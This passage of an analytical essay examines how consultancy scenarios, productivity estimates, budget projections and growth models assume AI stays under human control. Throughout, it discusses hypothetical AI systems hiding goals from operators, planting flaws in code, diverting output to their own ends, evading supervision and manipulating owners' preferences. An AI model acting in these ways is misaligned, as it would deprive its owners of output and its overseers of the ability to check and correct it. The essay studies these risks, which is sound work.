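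The consultancies may also believe that loss of control is unlikely within the periods they cover. That is easier to accept for Deloitte's scenarios, which run to 2027, than for BCG's, which run to 2050. Lang and colleagues describe the Singularity as not very likely. The BCG Henderson Institute, which led the work, says that exponential growth through AI and robotics could make the future almost unimaginably different, but that its analysis points elsewhere. The chapter on shocks gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether "low" means one in ten or one in ten thousand. The difference matters to clients because such an event might end all businesses, including theirs.

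A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but even a proven motive would not make it a mistake to omit loss of control. A flood insurance salesman has a reason to exaggerate floods, but he may still be right that the river is rising. To show that EY or BCG should have included loss of control, a critic would need evidence about AI.

Commercial incentives can also influence a scenario when everyone who writes it is sincere. A partner who thinks advanced AI will be uncontrollable is perhaps less likely to spend years helping companies install it, and more likely to have left before the firm starts its scenario workshop. This is speculation, but if it is right, the remaining authors could write exactly what they believe and the result could still reflect the firm's commercial interest.

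### How to tell the explanations apart

A commercial interest in AI is not enough to keep a company from discussing the problem of controlling it. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that sells AI, and its researchers have published a long strategy for dealing with misaligned systems. Organisations without that interest can also leave the problem out, as the OECD does in its trajectories to 2030. But these are different kinds of document, and a good comparison would hold the subject, audience and period constant.

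EY's government set and the British government's scenarios come fairly close to that. Both look to 2030, are written for officials, and include AI at or near general intelligence. In EY's set, AI strains institutions by moving too fast, while in the British scenario Take-Off, the leading system hides its own goals from its operators. The incentive argument would predict this difference, but the Government Office for Science also worked with specialists from the AI Security Institute, so expertise explains it equally well. Separating the two explanations would take several more pairs, including consultancy reports written with similar specialists.

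A second comparison would be between two documents by the same firm. A consultancy might publish scenarios for all its clients and also write a paid report on AI risk for a defence ministry. If the firm puts the probability of losing control of AI by 2035 at 5% in the paid report but calls it negligible in the public scenarios, it can't have left the risk out of the scenarios because it didn't believe in it. If it calls the risk negligible in both, it is probably sincere. Finding the subject only in the paid report would prove little, because the ministry may have asked for it.

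Timing might also help test the incentive argument. If the argument is right, loss of control should appear in a firm's scenarios soon after the firm has a service to sell that addresses it, regardless of developments in AI research. Deloitte made governance and trust two of its main priorities when it began writing about agents, but agents also became more capable and more common between its two sets of scenarios, so either commercial incentives or progress in AI could explain the change.

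The stakes are higher when the readers are officials. EY says that its government scenarios "do not constitute policy recommendations", then follows them with proposals such as mandatory testing for high-risk uses and rules on interoperability. *Four futures of AI*, a companion text from EY, asks public leaders whether they will shape AI's future or respond to it. Lang and colleagues advise companies to join the working groups that write global AI standards. The firms and their clients clearly hope to influence policy. Showing that they have done so would take evidence from governments, such as a ministry's strategy that adopts a consultancy's scenarios along with its list of risks.

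## Control in estimates of AI's effect on productivity and GDP

PwC's growth figures came largely from a productivity gain that the firm chose for each scenario. Many economists instead try to build that gain up from measurements, estimating which tasks AI can do, how much cheaper it makes them, and what this adds up to across the economy. The result is usually a single percentage for the next decade or so, which a finance ministry can put straight into its plans. The calculation depends on control over AI in three places, although nothing in it refers to control.

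### The task-based formula

The method treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI can help with. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated the best-known version in 2024 and published it the following year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. It says that the productivity gain for a whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks. This holds as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, and it is an approximation that suits small changes best. Each half of the product has two parts:

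Productivity gain = (share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating) × (saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost)

Acemoglu counts 19.9% of tasks in the American economy as exposed, meaning that AI could do all or most of the task. Automating many of these would cost more than it saved, so he keeps only 23% of them, a proportion he borrows from a study of computer vision. That leaves about 4.6% of all tasks. To estimate the saving on these tasks, he averages the gains found in two experiments with AI assistants, 40% in professional writing and 14% in customer service. The resulting 27% applies only to labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

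In an economy of 1,000 equally expensive tasks, AI would make 46 of them about a seventh cheaper and not affect the rest. This would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, by 0.66% over ten years. GDP would rise more, by about 1% according to MIT Sloan, because more productive firms also invest more.

The first draft put the gain slightly higher, at no more than 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The difference seems to come from the labour share alone. A share of 57% makes the cost saving 15.4% instead of 14.4%, which gives a gain of 0.71%. Acemoglu also thinks that 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, while many later uses will involve harder ones, where success depends on context and has no objective measure.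 Allowing for this brings his estimate below 0.53%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other researchers have put different numbers into much the same formula:

| | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton | *Scaling Laws* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of economy exposed | 19.9% | 40% | 19.9% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23% | Left out |
| Effect on labour | 27% saving | 25% saving, rising to 40% | 175% productivity gain |
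| Result | 0.66% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | About 20% in ten years |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's 20%, although both start from the same ratings of tasks. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) explains that most of the gap comes from how the two estimates treat the middle of the ratings' five categories, which covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. The people who made the ratings also gave each category a score for convenience, and the middle one scored 0.5. Acemoglu takes this to mean that AI could do half of each task, and he leaves the category out because he counts only tasks that are more than half automatable. Arnon uses the original definition and treats these tasks as 70% automatable.

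Arnon also lets the affected share of GDP rise from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, and the labour saving rise from 25% to 40%. He multiplies the result by an adoption rate taken from the history of computers and cloud services, so the boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches 20% by extrapolating from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Its calculation makes no allowance for exposed tasks that aren't worth automating. It also uses a productivity gain of 175% where the formula calls for a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. If output per hour rises by 175%, an hour's work takes about 22 minutes, which saves 64% of the labour. With that saving and Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, the formula gives about 1.7%,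 close to Penn Wharton's figure for 2035. The difference shows how much of the 20% comes from these two choices, though 1.7% isn't necessarily a better forecast, because the formula is a poor approximation for changes this large.

The banks and consultancies tend to be more optimistic. MIT Sloan quotes a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI will add 7%, or $7 trillion, to global GDP over ten years. AI would have to affect nearly half of all tasks, instead of one in 22, to produce that 7% with Acemoglu's cost saving. McKinsey's estimate of $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year covers particular business uses of generative AI, while its estimate of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion, which MIT Sloan also quotes, covers AI much more broadly. None of these figures is directly comparable with American TFP. The International Monetary Fund's claim that AI will affect almost 40% of the world's jobs is even less comparable,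 since it corresponds only to the first number in the formula.

### What budget offices have done with AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares projections for the US Congress, has moved from describing AI's effects to including them in those projections. In December 2024, CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* called the direction, size and timing of the effects on the federal budget uncertain. By February 2026, CBO was projecting faster productivity growth as firms adopt generative AI (CBO, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that CBO expects output to be 1% higher in 2036 than without AI, and that it lists this growth among its main uncertainties.

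That is about 0.1 percentage points a year. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines what would happen to the federal budget if AI added another 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business. An extra half point would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years and 16% larger after thirty, and federal debt would end up lower by 39% of GDP. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would forecast a bigger boost than CBO does, though he doesn't think anyone can know the real number.

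Other fiscal studies from the same period vary similar assumptions. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that a Yale team modelled five years of productivity growth at 2.5%, up from 1.8% over the past decade. In the most favourable version, workers move gradually into new jobs and the deficit shrinks. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, adds AI-specific effects, including lower mortality, changes in how many people work, and higher defence spending. Defence spending is the closest of these to a cost of dangerous AI, but it would presumably go towards protection from other countries rather than from governments' own AI systems.

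Dynan and colleagues are unusually open about what they leave out. They exclude AI's effects on national security and the regulation of AI, and they describe three other outcomes that they don't examine: AI might have little effect, it might help lower earners most, or people might choose to work less. A reader could stretch "national security" to cover loss of control, but none of the three outcomes involves AI doing damage. In these budget studies, uncertainty about AI is mostly uncertainty about how large the gain will be and who will receive it.

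### Savings on tasks done as asked

The control assumption first enters in the definition of exposure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) describes the standard test as whether AI could halve the time a task takes "while preserving quality". The ratings that Arnon uses likewise concern how much of a task an AI could complete at high quality. People and GPT-4 supplied the ratings by judging what AI could do, on the assumption that it does the task properly. The raters were not asked whether an AI that writes good code might sometimes plant a flaw in it, so a programming task would count as exposed even if the AI did this.

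The savings come from experiments, which are better evidence, but the experiments tested AI as an assistant to a worker. In the customer service study, the AI suggested replies and a person decided whether to send them. Other studies that Arnon draws on tested ChatGPT-3.5 for writing, GPT-4 for consulting and GitHub Copilot for programming. In every study, the person using the tool could ignore its output. The experiments therefore measured the value of AI under a worker's close supervision. Economists then apply the savings to tasks that firms will automate over the next decade, often with much less supervision.

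Arnon says his analysis leaves out new products, AI's effect on innovation, and changes in product quality, "including potential decreases". This limit on scope covers ordinary mistakes, such as a badly drafted contract. But it appears after the projections, and the headline figure of 1.5% comes with a more general warning about limited data.

### The cost of checking AI's work

These estimates account for some of the time spent on supervision. If a customer service agent spends ten seconds reading a suggested reply, the experiment's measured time includes those ten seconds, so the 14% gain is net of them. The estimates effectively hold supervision constant at whatever level the workers in the experiments chose.

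That may not be enough once AI does more of the work. Arnon estimates that AI could do an entire job without significant human oversight in only about 1% of cases. For more than a quarter of American employment, it could do 90% to 99% of the work with minimal oversight. But the formula has no separate term for the wages of the people who provide that oversight. Arnon raises the labour saving from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, which assumes that checking won't grow quickly enough to use up the extra 15 percentage points.

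Even a little extra checking can remove much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes by hand and 45 minutes with AI, including a quick read-through. If a colleague then spends five minutes on a second check, the firm loses a third of the saving. If the second check takes 15 minutes, the firm saves no time by using AI.

The evidence behind the projections reveals little about how much time it takes to check AI's work. Arnon lists seven studies of generative AI, which measured outcomes such as speed, completed tasks, written quality and the number of applicants hired. None of the outcomes he lists is time spent checking. The studies show that AI can save time on balance under fairly light supervision, with gains of around 10% to 55%. They can't show how much of those gains would remain if a bank or hospital required enough checking to catch a system hiding its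 mistakes.

Acemoglu argues that AI has difficulty learning tasks that have no objective measure of success. Supervisors have difficulty checking such tasks for the same reason. A poor investment strategy, for example, can look sensible for years. Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53% allows for AI doing these tasks less well, but not for the extra people a firm might hire to check its work.

AI might also make checking cheaper. One model can review another's code far faster than a person could, and AI developers already use AI this way. The firm could easily keep that saving if the reviewing model is trustworthy, but otherwise it has paid for a review it shouldn't rely on. So a forecast in which AI does the checking depends more on whether AI is aligned, even though supervision appears in it as a smaller cost.

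### Rare, large losses

The formula adds up savings across tasks and has no term for an unlikely event that affects the whole economy at once. If an AI system cut costs every year until 2034 and then shut down the payments network, an estimate based only on savings would include the lower costs but not the damage from the shutdown.

The following figures are an illustration, and neither the checking cost nor the probability comes from a study. They start from Acemoglu's 0.66% and suppose that extra checking consumes a third of the saving, that there is a 2% chance over the decade of losing 10% of GDP because people lose control of AI, or both:

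| | Expected gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.66% |
| Extra checking consumes a third of the saving | 0.44% |
| 2% chance of losing 10% of GDP | 0.46% |
| Both | 0.24% |

Checking reduces the cost saving from 14.4% to 9.6%, so the gain is 4.6% times 9.6%, or 0.44%. The possible disaster subtracts 2% of 10%, or 0.2 percentage points. The table probably understates the effect of checking, because a smaller saving also makes fewer tasks worth automating. If the share of tasks worth automating fell from 23% to 18%, the gain with extra checking would be 0.34%.

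The subtraction for the disaster treats the lost 10% as permanent, like the productivity gain. A country that lost a tenth of its output for one year and then recovered would suffer much less. The subtraction is also an average over very different outcomes. In 98 cases out of 100 there is no disaster and the original estimate is right, while in the other two the country is about 9% poorer. Most people would pay more than 0.2% of GDP to avoid that gamble, and economists who calculate welfare, including some who consider extinction, account for this aversion to risk.

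GDP forecasts don't normally subtract anything for pandemics or wars, and a general forecast of the economy can reasonably treat a loss of control over AI the same way. CBO's baseline, for example, shows what would happen if current laws generally stayed the same, and it isn't meant as a prediction that there won't be a war. But an estimate of what AI adds should probably account for the risk, because a loss of control would be one of AI's effects, whereas a pandemic would happen with or without AI.

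Acemoglu partly breaks with this pattern by considering that AI may create new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. If a company earns $10 billion from adverts that exploit people's weaknesses, that revenue appears in GDP, even if the public would have paid more than $10 billion to be rid of the adverts. He therefore separates AI's effect on GDP from its effect on welfare and allows AI to increase one while reducing the other, which simpler versions of the method can't do. However, the harmful algorithms do what their owners want, so this is closer to misuse than to loss of control. The harm is also steady and grows with revenue, so it is a poor model of a sudden failure. Someone who wanted to add loss of control to a GDP estimate could still start from his distinction between GDP and welfare.

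### When reliability matters more than loss of control

Perhaps the best reply is that these estimates concern fairly modest systems. For an AI assistant that drafts emails, the important questions are how often it makes mistakes and how long people take to find them. In the illustrative numbers, extra checking subtracts a certain 0.22 points. If the chance of losing 10% of GDP were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50, the disaster would subtract only 0.01 points on average, and it would be strange to worry about it before the checking. The two would matter equally if the chance were about 2.2%.

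Modest systems can also do only limited damage by failing. Suppose every AI system in Acemoglu's forecast stopped working on the same day, and firms took a month to go back to their old methods. If nobody did any of the affected tasks during that month, the country would lose 4.6% of the month's output, or about 0.4% of a year's. Other work might depend on those tasks, so the true loss could be several times larger. After that month, the economy would be roughly where it was before AI. Leaving out loss of control therefore seems a reasonable simplification for Acemoglu's estimate, CBO's 1% and Penn Wharton's figure for 2035. These estimates also leave out changes in the cost of supervision, which is harder to defend.

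The argument depends on people being able to take the work back from AI. It gets weaker as firms dismiss the staff who knew the old methods, and as AI systems gain access to payments, power supplies and the like, where damage isn't limited to the automated tasks. It also gets weaker if the predicted saving comes from removing human checks, because the forecast then counts the loss of a safeguard as a gain. None of this happens at a particular date. Penn Wharton's projection runs to 2075 and stays modest throughout, with AI affecting around 15% of GDP, but it is open to question whether AI will remain so limited for fifty years.

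Subtracting 0.2 points from the 20% in *Scaling Laws* makes almost no difference, but this doesn't show that loss of control matters less when AI is more productive. The subtraction assumes that the chance and size of a disaster stay the same while AI goes from slightly useful to transforming the economy. If AI affected a fifth of all tasks, a month's interruption would cost four times as much as in Acemoglu's forecast, even before any other work stopped. A system that nearly tripled output per hour would also produce far more than its supervisors could read.

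In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, AI adds a full percentage point to annual total factor productivity growth for thirty years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and new capital replaces their labour. All the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. If that capital stopped doing what its owners wanted, the country couldn't simply return to its old methods, because many of the people who used them would have left the workforce years earlier. The Treasury would also have spent decades planning around the extra revenue.

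## AI labour as owned capital in growth models

In the budget scenario where AI pushes 6% of workers out of the labour force, people still do most of the work. Growth theorists ask what would happen if AI could do all of it. Their models cover decades with a handful of equations, so a reader can find exactly where they assume AI stays under control.

### From machines that need workers to machines that replace them

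The models start from a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The textbook version is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, A is productivity, and α is the weight on capital, often set at about a third. At that weight, if a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. Each further machine adds less, while the existing ones keep wearing out. Saving therefore can't sustain growth for ever, and in the long run growth has to come from better technology or a larger population.

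AI labour changes this if firms can build more of it. If there are N AI workers, each as good as a person at every task, total labour is L + N instead of L. A country can't double its human workforce by next year, but it can double its data centres if it saves enough. When it doubles both its machines and its AI workers, output nearly doubles too. Population no longer limits growth, because people can accumulate labour.

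Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simplify this by letting one kind of capital serve as both machine and AI worker. They define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, and they divide work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs for them. A frontier of automation moves through these tasks year by year. Behind it, a unit of capital does the same job as a unit of labour, and ahead of it only people can do the work. Once the frontier has passed the last task, output is simply:

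Y = A × (K + L)

The millionth unit of capital now adds as much as the first. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, capital eventually grows at a rate of sA − δ, and output grows with it. Korinek and Suh let a household choose how much to save. Its choice depends on its impatience, ρ, and on η, which measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption. Long-run growth is then:

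g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

In their numerical illustration, A is 0.5, ρ is 0.04, δ is 0.1 and η is 2, which gives growth of 18% a year, so output doubles about every four years. By their formula, the household has to save 56% of output.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI that anyone can run online, includes much more of the engineering. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. Training larger AI systems widens the range of tasks they can do, and running more copies puts more "digital workers" on each task. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others. As before, labour gradually becomes something people can accumulate. Epoch AI warns that the growth estimates may be too low because the model holds general productivity constant, so AI speeds up research only into its own hardware and software.

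### When growth accelerates and what happens to wages

Wages can collapse well before AI does everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stays scarcer than capital, and better paid, until the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. That threshold is one half if capital and labour are equal, and 91% in an example with ten times as much capital as labour. In that example, wages rise steeply until about 83% of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85%. Building more capital delays the fall because it makes the remaining human work more valuable.

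After full automation, one more worker adds exactly what one more unit of capital adds. From the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage works out at about 1.4, and after full automation it is 0.5. Their different cases give very different results:

| What the case assumes | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
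| AI takes over every task within 20 years | Settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| One input, such as minerals, can't be expanded | Eventually stops | Fall to the return on capital |
| AI also automates research | Keeps accelerating | Rise, though labour's share falls |

In another case, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

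The case with automated research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). More capital produces more research, which raises A, which produces more capital. Past a certain threshold, output in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. In Korinek and Suh's version, if existing knowledge makes new discoveries neither easier nor harder and machines do 30% of research, this happens once machines do more than 70% of ordinary production. The infinity should not be taken literally, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually.

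There are good reasons to doubt the faster cases. Aghion and colleagues suggest that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls these limits "weak links". He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, adds that rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete. This counts as depreciation, so investors need higher returns to break even. If the depreciation rate δ in Korinek and Suh's formula rises from 10% to 30% a year, long-run growth falls from 18% to 8%, and growth stops when δ reaches 46%.

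### Where the output goes

These disagreements are all about how much the economy produces. The production function doesn't specify who gets the output. An AI system that builds ten warehouses for its owner adds the same amount to Y as one that builds ten warehouses to house copies of itself. The formula can represent a system that sabotages its own work, as a lower A, but it can't represent one that works extremely well for its own ends.

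Korinek and Suh assign the output in a different equation. A "representative household" starts with all the labour and capital, and its capital changes as follows:

Change in capital = output − wear and tear − the household's consumption

The household either consumes what the economy makes or adds it to its own capital. The model has no term for output that goes to ends no person chose. This is the strong form of the control assumption, because in the AGI cases capital performs nearly all the work, and the household still decides what happens to every unit of output.

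The equation in GATE includes more kinds of investment but does the same thing. Decisions are also more explicit in GATE, where a "benevolent social planner" decides how much computing power each task gets, and so where every digital worker works. Epoch AI uses a planner, as is common in growth theory, to avoid guessing how AI markets will be organised. The digital workers carry out whatever allocation the planner chooses.

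Economists would normally defend such equations as bookkeeping, and for a tractor or a power station that's all they are, because neither can receive the income it produces. When the capital can make plans and place orders, the assumption that its income goes to somebody else becomes a substantive claim about the world.

### What the models say about control

Korinek and Suh mention existential risk once, in their review of earlier research, where they call it crucial to discussions of AGI. None of their equations or results depends on that sentence. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios for a wider audience, highlights two things that determine output and wages: how complex the tasks are and how fast AI improves.

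Korinek and Suh touch on control indirectly when they discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. They also calculate what happens if a government slows automation to protect wages. In their 20-year AGI scenario, the government starts doing this in about year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Korinek and Suh treat the pace of automation here as something a government can choose.

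They add that judging may not stay a human job, because if AI proved much fairer than human judges, it might become hard to justify leaving cases to people. They discuss this as a question about employment, but judges also settle who owns what. If AI did the judging, a household that relies on its legal title to the capital would need AI to uphold that title.

Epoch AI's list of GATE's limitations includes data shortages, technical progress outside AI, retraining, market power and new kinds of work, but not control, property rights or catastrophe. The "strategic behaviour" it mentions is that of AI companies, which might hold back a system for commercial reasons. Users can add uncertainty only about how many tasks AI will be able to do. They can also cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation. In the basic version, such a cap can only make the household worse off, because the planner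 already makes the best possible choices and nothing can go wrong.

According to Economic Forces, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* claims that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Economic Forces replies that labour's share falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or the return on capital would have to stay above what savers demand however much capital there was. It also argues that, until labour's share reaches zero, a capital tax would hurt workers by discouraging investment.

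Both conditions concern technology and saving. In the model that Economic Forces uses, workers and owners of capital divide all output between them. The tax that Trammell and Patel propose also depends on owners receiving the income. If the income stayed with AI systems that nobody could direct, the owners wouldn't have the money to pay the tax.

### Owning a system and controlling it

Legally owning something doesn't guarantee control of it in practice. When pirates seize a cargo ship, the shipping company still owns it and a court would rule in the company's favour, but the pirates decide where the cargo goes. Usually the law can restore the owner's control, because a navy or a police force can take the ship back.

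An AI company might similarly own every chip in a data centre, along with the software, while the software controls the company's purchasing and payments. The owners would receive dividends only as long as the system kept sending them. If it stopped, suing it would be no use because they own it. They would need an engineer who could cut the power and a business that could survive the shutdown.

The following figures are an illustration and don't come from any study. A country's output doubles from 100 to 200, and AI makes 160 of it:

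| | Before AI | AI under control | AI diverts 70% of what it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without AI | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Made by AI | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Diverted to ends no person chose | 0 | 0 | 112 |
| Left for people | 100 | 200 | 88 |
| Measured output | 100 | 200 | 200 |

People have less than they had before AI, while measured output has doubled. They would break even if the AI diverted 62.5%. The example assumes that statisticians count the diverted goods as final output, as they would if the AI spent the money on new data centres. If they instead counted them as supplies that firms used up in production, measured output would be lower and the problem easier to see.

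The 70% is deliberately large, and if that share stayed fixed, growth would make up for the loss. Once total output passed 240, people would again have more than the original 100. But a small diversion can grow. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, people save 56% of output and their capital grows by 18% a year. If AI systems gained control of 1% of the capital and reinvested everything it produced, their capital would grow by 40% a year, with A at 0.5 and depreciation at 0.1, and would catch up with people's capital after about 21 years.

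During those years, total output grows faster than Korinek and Suh's model predicts, because the AI systems save more than people do. An economist watching only GDP would conclude that the forecast had been too cautious. (The calculation assumes that nobody notices or intervenes for two decades, which is a lot to assume.)

### Critics of the categories

Some critics trace the problem to the words "labour" and "capital" themselves. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the two words distinguish humans from non-humans but also carry expectations that AGI would break. By AGI he means AI that can found companies, learn new skills and operate robots after little practice. Such AI would resemble a workforce more than a machine in most of the ways that matter. An economist who classes it as capital may instead picture something like an injection-moulding machine, which poses no risk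 of overthrowing the factory owner.

Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI could never settle at a stable price. More workers create more opportunities for work, and more production makes a product cheaper, so AGI would increase both the demand for itself and its supply. This is less of a problem for growth theory than he suggests, because in Korinek and Suh's model supply equals demand at every moment even as the economy grows without end, and the equations already include capital that builds more capital.

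His point about force is stronger. Economics courses teach that trade makes both sides better off than isolation, but one side can sometimes profit more by taking what the other has. A growth model excludes that possibility if it treats every transfer of goods as a purchase, a wage or a return on investment.

Kulveit, who criticised economists for leaving fragile premises unwritten, questions how they treat property and consumption. A property right is often just a database entry backed by a state able and willing to enforce it, so assuming secure property means assuming something about who governs and with what power. Economic models ultimately value output by what it does for people, but AI systems with capital and goals of their own would also spend, and he thinks economists should probably count that spending as consumption. Neither GATE nor Korinek and Suh's model includes AI consumers.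 Adding them would mean specifying their goals and how much they control, and the 112 in the illustration would then have its own line.

Kulveit also points out that a tractor makes a farmer more productive but takes few decisions and can't learn another job. AI might multiply like capital while deciding and learning like labour. He compares people to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants, by persuasion or by choosing what the child sees. Such influence would be a problem even for an owner whose AI obeyed every order. In these models the household's preferences never change, so more consumption always counts as an improvement, even if the AI talked the household into wanting it.

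The economist Jakub Growiec proposes replacing capital and labour with hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether human or machine. A bricklayer's muscles and a crane are both hardware, while the bricklayer's know-how and an AI system's program are both software. This describes AI better than the old categories do, and it raises the question of whose instructions the hardware follows. But regrouping the inputs doesn't determine who gets the output, and an economist could use Growiec's categories and still assign all of it to a representative household.

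### How much the critics overturn

Defenders of the standard models can reply that critics rarely point to a wrong conclusion. Kulveit gives one example, the belief that comparative advantage will protect human wages. People keep some comparative advantage however good AI becomes, but if firms can cheaply start another copy of an AI worker, the wage people earn from that advantage may be far too low to live on. This is a fair criticism of some economists, but it has nothing to do with control, and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios already include a collapse in wages.

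The predictions about labour also hold if control is lost, because machines that can do every task push wages down whoever directs them. Losing control does change the prediction that owners will get rich. In the illustration, suppose that owners receive everything AI makes and doesn't divert, and that the government taxes this income at 50% to support people without jobs. The government collects 80 if AI is under control and 24 if AI diverts 70% of what it makes. The critics' case is therefore strongest against conclusions about inequality, taxes and who can afford what, which are usually the ones that governments care about.

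The effect of losing control on predictions of output is less clear. The predictions may well hold if nobody sees the loss coming, and in the earlier calculation, where AI reinvests everything, output grows even faster than forecast. But owners who expect to lose most of their returns won't invest. If the household in Korinek and Suh's model knew that 70% of what its capital produced would disappear, its effective return would fall from 0.5 to 0.15, and long-run growth would be 0.5% a year instead of 18%. The forecast of rapid growth therefore depends on owners trusting AI, whether or not they are right to.

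Perhaps the best reply is that economics already has a theory of disobedient workers, and it doesn't require the workers to be human. Principal-agent theory studies agents who act on someone else's behalf but know more than their employer and want something different, such as a manager who would rather have a private jet than a higher share price. It explains how pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal can bring the two sides' interests closer together.

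The theory depends on misconduct being detected and punished. Consider an employee who could steal £1,000 but would lose a job worth £20,000 to her if she were caught. She has no financial reason to steal as long as the chance of being caught is above 5%. For an AI system, that chance may be very small if its supervisors can't follow its work. An owner can threaten to retrain the system or switch it off, but this deters it only if the outcome matters to it and the owner can carry out the threat. With a human employee, an employer can also turn to courts and police that the employee doesn't run.

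Principal-agent theory gives economists a good way to describe the problem, and it could supply the missing term in the household's equation. But Korinek and Suh's household never has to monitor its capital, and the planner in GATE never has to pay a digital worker to be honest. To add the theory to either model, an economist would need to specify the AI's objectives, how often people catch it misbehaving and what they can do in response.

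## Economic models in which control can fail

The growth models that treat AI labour as owned capital have no term for AI that stops obeying its owners. Other economists have added one, usually as a probability that advanced AI kills everybody. Faster growth is always welcome in a model without this risk, but when the risk is included, the best policy may be to use AI for only a few years or not at all.

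### Growth at the price of a yearly risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but has a probability δ of ending humanity in each of those years. His rule is to keep it running as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is what people can expect to lose from running the AI for another year, and the right side is what they gain. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year, so society should never switch on an AI with a risk of 2% a year.

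At 1%, people should run the AI at first but stop it when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. As they get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, or utility, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility can never pass a ceiling. With today's consumption set at 1, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, Jones's formulas give:

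| γ | Value of a year of life at consumption c | Consumption when people should stop | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption grows 55-fold over 40 years. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while one with γ at 2 would stop after four and a half years. Jones finds the results for γ at 2 or more much easier to defend, and he calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet a planner with logarithmic utility would use AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%.

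### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. If humanity survives, it enjoys faster growth from then on. When γ is 2, today's utility is 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone choosing between infinite consumption and today's living standards for ever would therefore accept up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction, about 14%. Jones assumes that living standards would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive and halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If AI brings 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. With nearly logarithmic utility, it is 93% for infinite consumption and 35% for 10% growth.

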